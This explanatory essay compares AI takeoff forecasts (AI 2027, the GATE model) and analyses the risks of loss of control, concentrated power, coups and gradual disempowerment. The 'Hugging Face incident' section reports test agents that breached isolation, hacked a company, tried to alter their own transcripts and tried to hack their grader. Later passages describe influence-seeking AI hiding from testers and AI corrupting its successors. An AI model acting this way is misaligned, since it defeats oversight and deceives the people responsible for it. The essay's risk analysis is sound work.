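In the GATE model, output depends on the work done on all tasks and on the stock of ordinary capital. Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so the tasks people still do limit the gains from automating the others. At each stage of automation, output therefore has a ceiling if capital does not grow, even with unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks.

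| Share of tasks automated | Highest output if workers can't change tasks | Highest output if workers move freely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times the starting level | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 45 times |

### GATE's default results

80,000 Hours reports that GATE starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks. With the default settings, world output doubles within five years and is by then growing 20% a year. After 15 years, output is 30 times as large, 500 billion AI workers are active, and annual growth has reached 50%.

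GATE's designers set the initial share of automated tasks so that the model reproduces actual world spending on computing. A starting figure of 10% would therefore be a result of that calibration, not an assumption. They mention 10% or 20% only as possible interpretations of the point where automation begins to matter.

The growth figures are consistent. Doubling output in five years requires average growth of 15% a year, and a further 15-fold rise over ten years requires 31%, which lies between the reported 20% and 50%. The 500 billion AI workers would be about 140 times the human workforce. If they were spread evenly over all tasks, the model's formula would give about a 25-fold rise in output without extra capital, so a 30-fold rise is plausible.

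But the starting 10% can't produce the first doubling. According to the formula, AI must automate about a third of all tasks before output can double with the same capital, or about a quarter if capital doubles too. The early boom therefore depends on how quickly automation spreads, which in turn depends on the unknown amount of compute that full automation requires.

General technology never improves in GATE. AI can improve chips and algorithms by funding more research on them, but it can't invent better materials or medicines. This omission probably makes the model's growth estimates too low. It also means that growth should eventually level off once AI has automated everything, as models in which only investment drives growth often predict.

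### What the frictions do

Even the default settings include a severe friction, because buying chips quickly drives up their cost. The model's cost multiple is

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / (8x)

where x is the computing power added in a year divided by the existing stock.

| Computing power added in a year, as a share of the stock | Cost compared with buying slowly |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
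| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |

The purchases in the first row only replace the 30% of the stock that wears out each year. Doubling the stock in a year costs more than ten times the normal price. Spreading the purchases over several years is far cheaper, which is one reason GATE produces a gradual takeoff.

Users can add other frictions. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much compute each task will require. With uncertainty switched on, the planner invests more cautiously because automation might stall. Another setting accounts for companies capturing only part of the benefit from their research, which leads them to do too little of it. A third stops workers from moving to new tasks, and the ceilings above show how much that matters in the late stages. All of these lower or delay growth. 80,000 Hours reports that the economy still changes extremely fast with extra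 frictions, but gives no figures.

### The assumptions that separate them

| | *AI 2027* | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| What AI takes over first | Coding, then AI research | The easiest tasks in any industry |
| What the public would notice | Little change in daily life until shortly before superintelligence | Several years of faster growth and changing work |
| Main source of growth | Better software on the same chips | More chips, capital and digital workers |
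| What speeds up software research | AI researchers | More spending |
| Default limit on software efficiency | None specified | 10,000 times the 2025 level |

Alexander expects hacking to be an early exception to the public calm. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he predicts that AI will frighten people with cyberattacks before biological weapons, partly because it is improving so quickly at coding. In GATE, the warning is the growth rate, which rises over several years before AI can do everything.

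The two works differ most in what drives software research. GATE starts from data on the chess program Stockfish, which suggest that λ, the exponent on research labour, is 0.4. At that value, a thousandfold increase in research labour makes software progress about 16 times as fast. GATE then assumes that a 1% increase in spending buys only 0.35% more research labour. The exponent on spending is therefore 0.14, so a thousandfold increase in spending makes progress only 2.6 times as fast.

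Under that assumption, the first step in *AI 2027* is impossible. Making software progress five times as fast would require global spending on software research to rise about 100,000-fold, from GATE's starting value of $5 billion a year to around $500 trillion, which is more than four times the world's annual output.

The assumption is reasonable for human researchers, because they are scarce and part of any budget increase goes to higher pay. It makes much less sense once a company can buy research labour by running more copies of an AI. GATE lets users raise the 0.35 to 1, which restores the original λ. The returns to research effort then rise from 0.44, well below the threshold for an accelerating software loop, to 1.25, somewhat above it. Kokotajlo and Lifland also single out this feature of GATE, which they think makes its takeoff less aggressive. They prefer models in which better software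 directly increases the amount of research.

Changing this assumption alone would not turn GATE into *AI 2027*, because GATE also limits how far software can improve. Progress slows steadily as software approaches that limit. After a 100-fold improvement, progress has slowed by half if the limit is 10^4, but by only a sixth if it is 10^12, the default in Davidson's earlier model.

GATE's designers call the limit highly speculative, and their notes give 10^5 in one place and 10^4 in another. They say algorithms have improved about 10,000-fold since 2014 and think another 10,000-fold improvement is more likely than not. That is a reason to expect at least this much progress, but it is weak evidence of where progress ends. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider 10^4 far too low. Their argument is better, although 10^12 is also a guess.

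Some arguments also support GATE's emphasis on the wider economy. Erdil and Barnett, as summarised by Kokotajlo and Lifland, note that research explains only about 20% of labour productivity growth. They expect a software loop to improve efficiency less than tenfold after accounting for the need for chips and data. They also think AI might automate ordinary work before AI research, because research requires such varied abilities.

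Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that research could unlock enormous capabilities quickly even if most of AI's economic value comes from other work. They expect companies to automate AI research early because they have strong incentives and plenty of data. The rapid automation of coding at Anthropic supports this expectation but doesn't settle it, because coding is the part of AI research whose results a computer can most easily check.

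### How the forecasts have fared

The people behind *AI 2027* have pushed back their forecasts. An update to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) records that Lifland lengthened his timelines noticeably, but not greatly, in May 2025 after feedback. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both the timeline and takeoff models. It puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did. That would mean 2030 to 2032 if counted from March 2027, the story's date for this milestone, although the story's dates never exactly matched the authors' medians.

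Much of the delay comes from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The revision is therefore more directly about when a takeoff would begin than how fast it would go afterwards.

FutureSearch, a forecasting group that worked on the original timelines, had already expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. Its forecasters also expected a slower takeoff, with a combined median of one year for the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3 years. Only three people contributed to that estimate, but it suggests that the result depends a good deal on who is forecasting.

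Evidence from 2026 also points to a later start. The estimates by Anthropic and Redwood Research both imply that AI had not doubled Anthropic's pace of progress by the spring, but *AI 2027* requires a fivefold speedup by March 2027. In Epoch AI's November test, no model met the institute's standard for employees. Reaching a superhuman coder by March would require a very sudden improvement.

This is evidence against the story's dates. It is much weaker evidence about whether a year would be enough to go from automated coding to superintelligence, because that part of the forecast begins with a system that doesn't yet exist. The group has moved on to a newer project, *AI 2040*, according to AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland.

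GATE is harder to grade because it is a tool for exploring assumptions, and its users choose the settings. But investment has grown quickly. GATE's default starting value for compute spending is $200 billion a year, based on what large AI companies spent in 2024. Spending on AI chips and data centres is now approaching $1 trillion a year, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same spending.

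GATE's default friction on buying chips looks too strong. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. Under the default formula, that expansion would have cost roughly 20 to 50 times the normal price, depending on how growth within the year is counted. No such increase occurred, and even when demand outran supply in early 2026, chip rental prices rose by only about 30%. Expansion may become more expensive at larger scales, when chipmakers need many new factories, but the default setting makes it expensive too soon.

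So far, the investment in GATE's scenario has happened without the economic growth that is supposed to follow it. World output has recently grown about 3% a year, far below the 15% average of GATE's first five years. 80,000 Hours notes that financial markets don't seem to expect any acceleration. This doesn't refute GATE if AI hasn't yet reached the level at which automation spreads.

### A slower start and a later software explosion

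Todd thinks a scenario between these two is quite likely. In it, AI keeps improving, but progress perhaps slows gradually after 2028 as companies find it harder to add computing power. AI remains much better at some things than others. It can't plan over long periods or keep learning on the job well enough to work autonomously, but it earns enough money and contributes to enough scientific breakthroughs to keep investment going. Sometime in the 2030s, researchers remove the last obstacles or find a new approach, and a software loop begins.

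He doesn't expect an automated coder in 2027 but thinks one is very possible within ten years. The AI Futures Project's revised date fits this scenario better than it fits the original story.

A later software explosion would give society more time to prepare, because AI would have visibly disrupted the world for years beforehand. Todd warns that it might also begin amid more intense conflict and with more robots already in use. The supply of chips would be larger too. If it grew by only 50% a year from 2027 to 2032, it would end up more than seven times as large, and proportionally more of the first automated researchers could run.

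This scenario would look much like a slow takeoff until the software loop began. Several years of gradual progress, driven mainly by chips and investment, would therefore not rule out a fast takeoff later.

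## Risks of a fast takeoff: sudden loss of control and concentrated power

A fast takeoff, whenever it began, would give people far less time than usual to notice problems and deal with them. Chan and colleagues worry that people could lose control of AI systems, and that anyone who kept control could gain power over everybody else. Either could also happen in a slower takeoff, so the case against a fast one depends on what speed adds to these risks.

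### Why speed makes it harder to stay in control

Suppose the first clear warning comes when effective compute is a hundredth of what an AI system would need to escape human control permanently. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, people would have about two years to respond. If progress were ten times as fast, they would have about ten weeks.

They might not get the warning at all. If a developer finishes a new model every three months, effective compute grows 1.8-fold between models at the recent pace, but more than 300-fold at ten times that pace. At the faster pace, the whole hundredfold gap would lie between one model and the next. Ord argues that such large jumps would take away society's chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful AI.

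These calculations assume that danger rises with effective compute and that people can't respond ten times as fast as they do now. AI might help them respond that fast, since Anthropic's agents have already outperformed human researchers on one safety problem. If all safety research became ten times as fast, ten weeks would produce about as much research as two years do today.

Ord expects AI to speed up work that creates risks more than work that reduces them. Safety also depends on deliberation inside companies and on public understanding, which AI may not speed up much. And a computer can measure training speed more easily than a model's honesty. Anthropic thinks that well-aligned models might solve safety problems that people haven't, or even be wise enough to stop development. But it also thinks people may be unable to build the tools they would need to tell whether things were going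 well.

Automation also takes people out of the research. Even on the low estimate, AI researchers would outnumber human ones by about 200 to one. If people check only as much work as they do now, they will see a tiny fraction of the total. They may also lose the expertise to recognise faults.

This matters less if AI can do the checking. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem, and cite OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra as evidence that recent systems have become harder to oversee. An AI checker might also share the faults of the system it checks, especially if the same company trained both in similar ways.

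A flaw can also spread from one AI system to its successors, because the older system may write the training code, produce the data and judge the results. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later one. Flaws could also spread by accident. Anthropic describes a future in which today's rare cases of misalignment become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors.

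Suppose each new generation has a 1% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that nobody notices and that all later generations inherit without correcting. The chance that the latest system has such a flaw is about 4% after four generations and 40% after 50. These figures are the same whether the 50 generations take one year or twelve, so speed adds to the danger only if people would have used the extra years to find and remove flaws. It is reasonable to assume they would, because developers often discover problems only after people have used a system for a while.

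The last part of the argument is that a fast takeoff could outpace defences that depend on slow physical work. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. If AI cut the design time for both from a year to a week, but producing and distributing the vaccine still took six months, the defenders would remain half a year behind. Chan and colleagues add that models capable of helping with biological weapons could arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

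Computer security is more balanced because AI can speed up both attack and defence, but organisations still take time to act. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a project to protect important systems. The bottleneck in defence then moved from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them.

The slow pace of physical work can also protect people. To do without human help, AI systems would need power plants, chip factories and robots, which take time to build. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time. AI may also become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give society more time to prepare.

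How reassuring this is depends on which abilities come first. A system that is superhuman only at mathematics can't do much harm by itself, but hacking is the skill a system would need to break out of its developer's computers and keep running elsewhere. Chan and colleagues describe persistent networks of escaped systems that would be hard to contain, and such networks could start on existing computers.

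### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of roughly 1,200 AI agents, each meant to work in isolation. The agents instead coordinated on a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity.

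Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats the incident as one of two main reasons to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. He acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. Similar but less serious incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

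The incident is strong evidence that current oversight is inadequate. OpenAI's barriers between the agents and between the agents and the internet failed. The attempt to alter transcripts is especially worrying because investigators depend on them to learn what happened.

The incident is much weaker evidence about a takeoff. The agents were taking hacking tests, not improving AI, so their success doesn't show that a software feedback loop has become self-sustaining. They had been told to hack and went beyond the limits of the task, so their behavior also doesn't show that AI systems generally seek power. The same failure could have happened even if AI progress had been slow.

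Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his personal judgement, and it assumes that hacking ability will improve faster than both alignment and defences.

His other reason is that AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. The published measurements don't establish how large the recent jump was or what caused it.

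Anthropic has since postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that the company is using the time to improve security, after finding more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The delay suggests that Anthropic didn't consider its existing safeguards good enough, but it doesn't show whether the next model would have accelerated research enough to start an intelligence explosion.

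### Who would control an explosion

Even if AI systems did exactly what their operators wanted, a fast takeoff could leave very few people in charge. Courts, legislatures, competitors and foreign governments can restrain a powerful company or state only while it can't vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre them. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion could give a company or state that ability.

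How far power would concentrate depends on which loops drive the explosion. Forethought expects the following pattern.

| Driver of the explosion | Who would control it | Countries most likely to be involved | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms | United States | Potentially very high |
| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with indirect influence from the chip supply chain | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Lower |
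| Software, chip technology and chip production | Owners of chips and algorithms, the chip supply chain, and much of mining, construction and energy | United States and its allies, China, the Gulf states and many others | Low |

A software explosion requires cooperation only from those who already own the chips or algorithms. Most AI computing power is in the United States, and most leading developers are American. Forethought thinks a large enough explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company. Once progress depends on better chips, a company needs firms such as TSMC and ASML, whose governments could demand something in return.

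A slower, more industrial takeoff could spread power over more countries and reduce the chance that one company dominates, but it could also increase the influence of authoritarian states. Forethought suggests that these states might have an advantage in an explosion that depends on rapid construction, because they can build quickly and face fewer regulatory obstacles.

A fast takeoff also magnifies small leads. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models are four months behind the best closed ones. At the recent growth rate, effective compute roughly doubles in four months. If growth were ten times as fast and the lag were still four months, the best closed models would have about 2,000 times the effective compute of the open ones.

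Forethought estimates that this is slightly more than the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Whether such a large advantage would be decisive depends on what the more capable system could do. An advantage in hacking might be usable immediately, but new weapons would still have to be tested and produced.

Rivals may also catch up by copying. A rival that stole a finished model could close the gap almost at once if it had enough chips to run it. Learning from the leader's published work or from the answers of its public models takes longer, and isn't possible if the leader keeps its newest systems secret. Chan and colleagues see the spread of technology as a possible safeguard against concentrated power. They also note that advances in fields where defence has the advantage could make the world more stable.

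Fear of a rival's decisive lead could cause a war. A state that expects to become defenceless in six months has a reason to act now, for example by attacking its rival's data centres. It might attack even if the software feedback loop would have died out. The risk of war therefore depends partly on what governments believe about a takeoff, and they may have to decide on poor evidence.

### AI-enabled coups

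People who want to seize power in a country usually need help from soldiers, police and officials, many of whom may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is about how a small group could use AI to take over. Chan and colleagues, citing it, argue that automating key functions of the state could reduce the number of people whose cooperation such a group needs. If AI systems guard buildings, process orders and monitor communications, fewer people are in a position to refuse.

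This assumes that governments have already handed over much of that work and that the systems obey whoever commands them, even when the orders are illegal. Chan and colleagues treat it as a longer-term danger. It doesn't require a fast takeoff, since a state that automated its army over twenty years would have the same weakness.

A fast takeoff adds the risk that a few people will have far better AI than anyone else before institutions can adapt. They might be executives or officials with privileged access to a system the public doesn't know exists. Even without an automated army, they could use it to persuade key decision-makers, for example. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, so Chan and colleagues want governments to start on them before such systems arrive.

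Making AI more obedient reduces the risk that AI systems will act against their operators, but it may help operators who want to act against everyone else. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to follow the law and telling the public what instructions govern the systems that governments use. They also suggest giving other branches of government and civil society their own AI tools, so that one office doesn't have all the best systems. Each of these measures requires someone to verify that the systems behave as described, which again depends on reliable oversight.

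### Watching automated research

An intelligence explosion could begin inside a company without outsiders noticing, because developers use their newest systems internally first. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must report. They propose that governments consider requiring companies to disclose incidents involving internal AI systems and much of the research data that Cunningham and colleagues ask for. Independent evaluators could also test systems before companies use them for AI research.

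Amodei wants evaluators to work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees, an arrangement like one banking regulators sometimes use. Punto Informatico reports that six METR researchers have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt the approach too.

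The arrangement may be weaker in practice. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies haven't given evaluators fully employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that risk reports and audits will achieve much unless someone can reject them, since a company could satisfy the wording of a law while evading its purpose. Evaluators who can only observe might detect an intelligence explosion but would have no power to stop it.

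### Slowing it down

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the wait could become longer over time. Amodei has suggested that legislation could set a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

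In Ord's terms, a waiting period sets a minimum generation time. The table shows how many generations would fit into a year if each waiting period had to end before work on the next generation began.

| Time to develop each generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

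A 14-day wait between generations would change little at today's pace, but if AI could develop a new generation in a week, the wait would cut the number of generations by two-thirds. A 90-day wait would limit AI to about four generations a year, which would rule out a singularity but not large jumps.

The table probably overstates the effect. During the wait, the previous model could keep doing research and prepare most of the next generation. A company might also make many small updates and argue that none of them counted as a new model. Ord and Chan's group both mention another option, capping how much capabilities may rise in a given period. That would deal with large jumps directly, but regulators would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily manipulate.

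In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that AI will bring great benefits, that companies can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not get there first. But he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are advanced enough for researchers to learn a lot from studying them. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to show the dangerous behaviour researchers needed to study.

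Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Elon Musk expects research to continue at its current pace but thinks companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might reduce misuse by outsiders, but it would not affect the software loop, which needs only the models a company uses internally. It could also widen the gap between those with access and everyone else.

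Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers saw Amodei's first essay as marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leading company has an interest in rules that also slow its competitors, though that doesn't make its safety arguments wrong.

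Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law for slowing research could let a government hold back every company except one it favours. Such a law would reduce the risk of losing control but create the concentration of power it should help prevent. Slowing research also delays medical advances and other benefits.

In the United States, AI legislation has largely stalled. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that to change when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, though the White House may resist. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* newspaper called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei's conditions give China some grounds for suspicion, since he also wants to restrict its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment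 to keep it from overtaking the United States during a slowdown (*Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express).

Anthropic argues that if only one company paused, another would take the lead. It says it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could gain the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. The inspections and trust behind earlier arms agreements took decades to build, so a fast takeoff would be over long before governments could build a comparable system from scratch.

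## Risks of a slow takeoff: gradual disempowerment

A takeoff lasting 5 to 20 years would give governments more time to set up inspections and build trust. During those years, people could also gradually hand over their work and much of their influence to AI. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could end as badly as a sudden takeover. They think this could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended, and they know of no plausible plan for stopping it.

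### The argument

The economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, so they pay wages. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a population that mostly obeys, so they have a reason to provide schools and courts and to listen to complaints. Law and morality matter too, but the argument requires only that this dependence is one reason institutions serve people.

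AI removes the need for human participation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the argument that people first lose their jobs and their part in economic decisions, AI-generated material changes how culture evolves, and the state becomes an effective AI-run bureaucracy in which citizens hardly participate. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) is mostly critical of the argument but accepts its point about culture. Until now, a culture that made its members unproductive tended to lose out to others. Once AI does the work, a society could keep getting richer even if its beliefs were terrible for its people.

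Competition then rewards those who replace people. Suppose two groups of companies start out the same size. In one group, staff check every important decision, and the companies grow by 10% a year. The other group leaves those decisions to AI and grows by 15%. After 20 years, the companies with human checks have 29% of the combined business, and after 50 years about 10%, even though none of them changed its policy. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so there is an incentive to drop such checks, but nobody knows how large the advantage would be in the wider economy.

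Losses in one area also make losses in others harder to reverse. A government that doesn't depend on workers has less reason to regulate the companies that replaced them. If AI produces most of what people read and watch, they may find it harder to agree that anything is wrong, let alone organise a response.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the end state as one in which people have permanently lost both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it. They might still be numerous, prosperous and formally in charge. Dependence on AI alone doesn't meet the definition, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules.

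### A state that no longer needs its workers

Consider a country that taxes all income at 25%. Its output doubles every ten years as AI takes over more of the work.

| | Today | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Income from capital, including AI | 40 | 150 | 380 |
| Tax revenue | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 25% | 5% |
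| Share of revenue lost if a fifth of workers stop working | 12% | 5% | 1% |

After 20 years, the government is four times as rich and could pay for much better schools and pensions. But a strike that would once have cost it 12% of its revenue would now cost 1%. (The real loss today would be more than 12%, because many machines stand idle without workers.) Workers have lost leverage to the owners of the data centres, who can threaten to move abroad.

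Suppose the government then cuts taxes on AI companies and pays for it by cutting pensions. Pensioners protest, but the automated offices keep running, and the government can clear the streets without having to persuade human police officers to do it. Citizens read in AI-written news that the country must keep up with its neighbour, which may be true. Every step has a sensible reason, and citizens can lose their political influence without any official wanting that to happen.

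*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the tokens that AI models process, compares such a country to rentier states, which live off resources such as oil. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where average incomes are high by world standards. Their governments share some of the oil money but allow citizens little political power. Norway is a counterexample because it grew rich on oil and stayed democratic. However, its democracy is older than its oil industry, and the state still relies on people's work.

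The paper recommends that governments pass the token tax early, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax would protect public revenue, but the state would still depend on AI companies rather than workers, so the tax would help people's incomes more than their influence.

### How it differs from unemployment, coups and sudden loss of control

People can lose their jobs without losing power. Pensioners don't work, but they vote, and politicians court them. People can also keep their jobs but no longer make any decisions in them. Accounts differ on whether disempowered people would be poor. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes AI displacing workers until they can't afford to survive, whereas *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows that people could stay prosperous throughout.

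Gradual disempowerment can result from many separate decisions by people and machines, none of them intended to cause it. It requires neither plotters, as a coup does, nor a hostile AI, as a sudden loss of control does.

There may still be a point of no return, even if nobody notices it. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (RAND, 2026), Moon and Boudreaux report that several theories predict one. Past a certain threshold, people may no longer have the skills, institutions and political standing they need to take decisions back. Their own model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions, to examine which coalitions can settle a question.

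A council of five that decides by majority is a simple illustration. With five human members, ten different groups of three can carry a vote. If an AI system that answers to none of them takes one seat, only four all-human groups of three remain. A second replacement leaves one such group, and a third leaves none. Each replacement looks much like the last, but the third ends human control. Anyone counting the remaining all-human groups could have predicted this. Moon and Boudreaux point out that no widely accepted measure of this kind exists for real societies.

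*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines people's actual use of language models for signs of disempowerment on a smaller scale. It treats deference to AI as a problem only when it has effects such as a distorted view of reality or value judgements that aren't really the person's own. The study also predicts that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Its evidence concerns individuals, so it can't settle whether society as a whole will be disempowered, since even well-advised citizens could live under a government that doesn't need them.

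### Would aligned AI, ownership or votes prevent it?

If AI is truthful and loyal, it should warn the people in charge of what is coming. Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies could lose power against their will. There are few of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and superhuman advisers could help them cooperate. A commenter on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* argues that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, would solve this problem.

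Defenders of the argument reply that an AI can be loyal to an institution, such as a tax office, without being loyal to any person in it. If a government made all its AI loyal to the president instead, it would be moving towards a personal dictatorship, which citizens and much of the state would resist. A leader might also knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as wealth and power for life in return for letting AI take over afterwards.

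People may not want truthful advice either. To make the best case he can for gradual disempowerment, Davidson imagines about 20 leading developers and hundreds of smaller companies competing to sell AI. Most customers prefer products that flatter them and play down distant risks. They dismiss warnings from the minority who use more truthful systems, and they come to accept AI spending a growing share of resources on worthless projects of its own. Davidson found this version of the argument more convincing than he had expected.

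He also objects that handing decisions to AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Under the definition above, a handover would count as permanent disempowerment only if people could never take the decisions back. They might never need to if the AI's values can be trusted, but that is hard to check in advance.

Owning capital might protect people even if they have no jobs. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, and Davidson sees no reason why humans would stop owning it. If AI systems earned money for themselves, governments could tax it at more than 50%. 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of Americans have a net worth above $100,000, and expects explosive growth to quickly make them multimillionaires. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, adds that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives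 and regulate AI.

All these protections depend on the state. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely off shares or welfare has no other income if the government stops protecting those sources. Legal authority can also become ceremonial. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't set the rates or decide how to spend the money.

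Critics answer that kings didn't lose their power unnoticed. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him. The comparison therefore supports the claim that formal authority can outlast real influence, but not the claim that people would give up their influence without resisting.

Much of the dispute is about how the economy, culture and the state affect one another. Davidson expects people to keep their influence over culture because they will be rich, and to stay rich partly because they can tax AI. Defenders of the disempowerment argument object that each answer assumes another area still serves people. But these areas serve people fairly well today, and Davidson asks why they wouldn't keep one another that way. A government that answers to voters can protect their property, and voters with property can fund independent media. Nobody has shown whether these effects would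 preserve people's influence or erode it.

Davidson guesses that complete disempowerment despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He finds it much easier to believe that elites would let markets take their course while everyone else lost influence. This weaker version has better support because it requires only that states and companies stop needing most people, not that the owners of AI also lose control. The difference between the two versions might not matter much to people outside the elite.

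### Would people have time to respond?

Slow change should be easier to correct. Davidson would leave most work on this risk until later, when people can see how it is developing and have powerful AI to help. He also thinks the most distinctive version of the argument requires AI to stay mildly misaligned for years, and he doubts that it would. Millions of systems, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, would be working on alignment all that time. They would probably either be aligned well enough to finish solving alignment or be so badly misaligned that the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

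Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises the scenarios for leaving out most of what sociologists know about change. In the scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects protest movements, counter-movements and differences between countries to redirect events or even reverse them. The change could also be abrupt, and he uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect superhuman AI, possibly before it exists.

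This is a good reason to distrust any smooth forecast of decline, but opposition doesn't always succeed. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) predicts popular pushes for reform but expects most to be badly directed. He thinks countries that slow down will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. In an interview with AXRP (2021), he imagines that people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI employees. They have no other workforce to turn to, and the AI employees could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

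Waiting also has a drawback that Davidson's advice doesn't fully address. People may understand the problem better in ten years, but the government in the example above would have less reason to listen to them. Measures that preserve the ability to respond, such as legal limits on automating the police, would be easier to pass while officials still depend on voters.

### Whether each risk belongs to one speed

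Todd's table lists sudden loss of control as a risk of a fast takeoff and gradual disempowerment as a risk of a slow one. Christiano's essay doesn't fit this division, because both of its parts are set in a world that already uses AI widely, yet the second ends in a sudden loss of control.

In the first part, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", AI makes society very good at pursuing whatever it can measure. For example, police forces trying to reduce reported crime prevent crime at first, but later they also suppress complaints and hide their failures. Companies increase profits by manipulating customers and regulators. People notice and fix some of these problems, until the system is so complex that they need AI to repair it, and that AI pursues measurable targets too. People really do get richer for a while, so even experts can't agree whether anything has gone wrong.

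In the second part, training also produces AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Their best way to gain influence is to be useful and seem harmless, so testers struggle to tell them from honest systems. The influence-seeking systems keep cooperating until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then start a chain of failures that leaves the influence-seeking systems in control.

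People might pass that point without noticing. For example, a city might have 20 days of food and a delivery system that runs on AI. If the system failed today, people could restore deliveries by hand in 10 days. Each year, experienced staff retire and old equipment disappears, which adds two days to the recovery time. In the sixth year, the city can no longer restore deliveries before its food runs out, though the AI system may be working better than ever.

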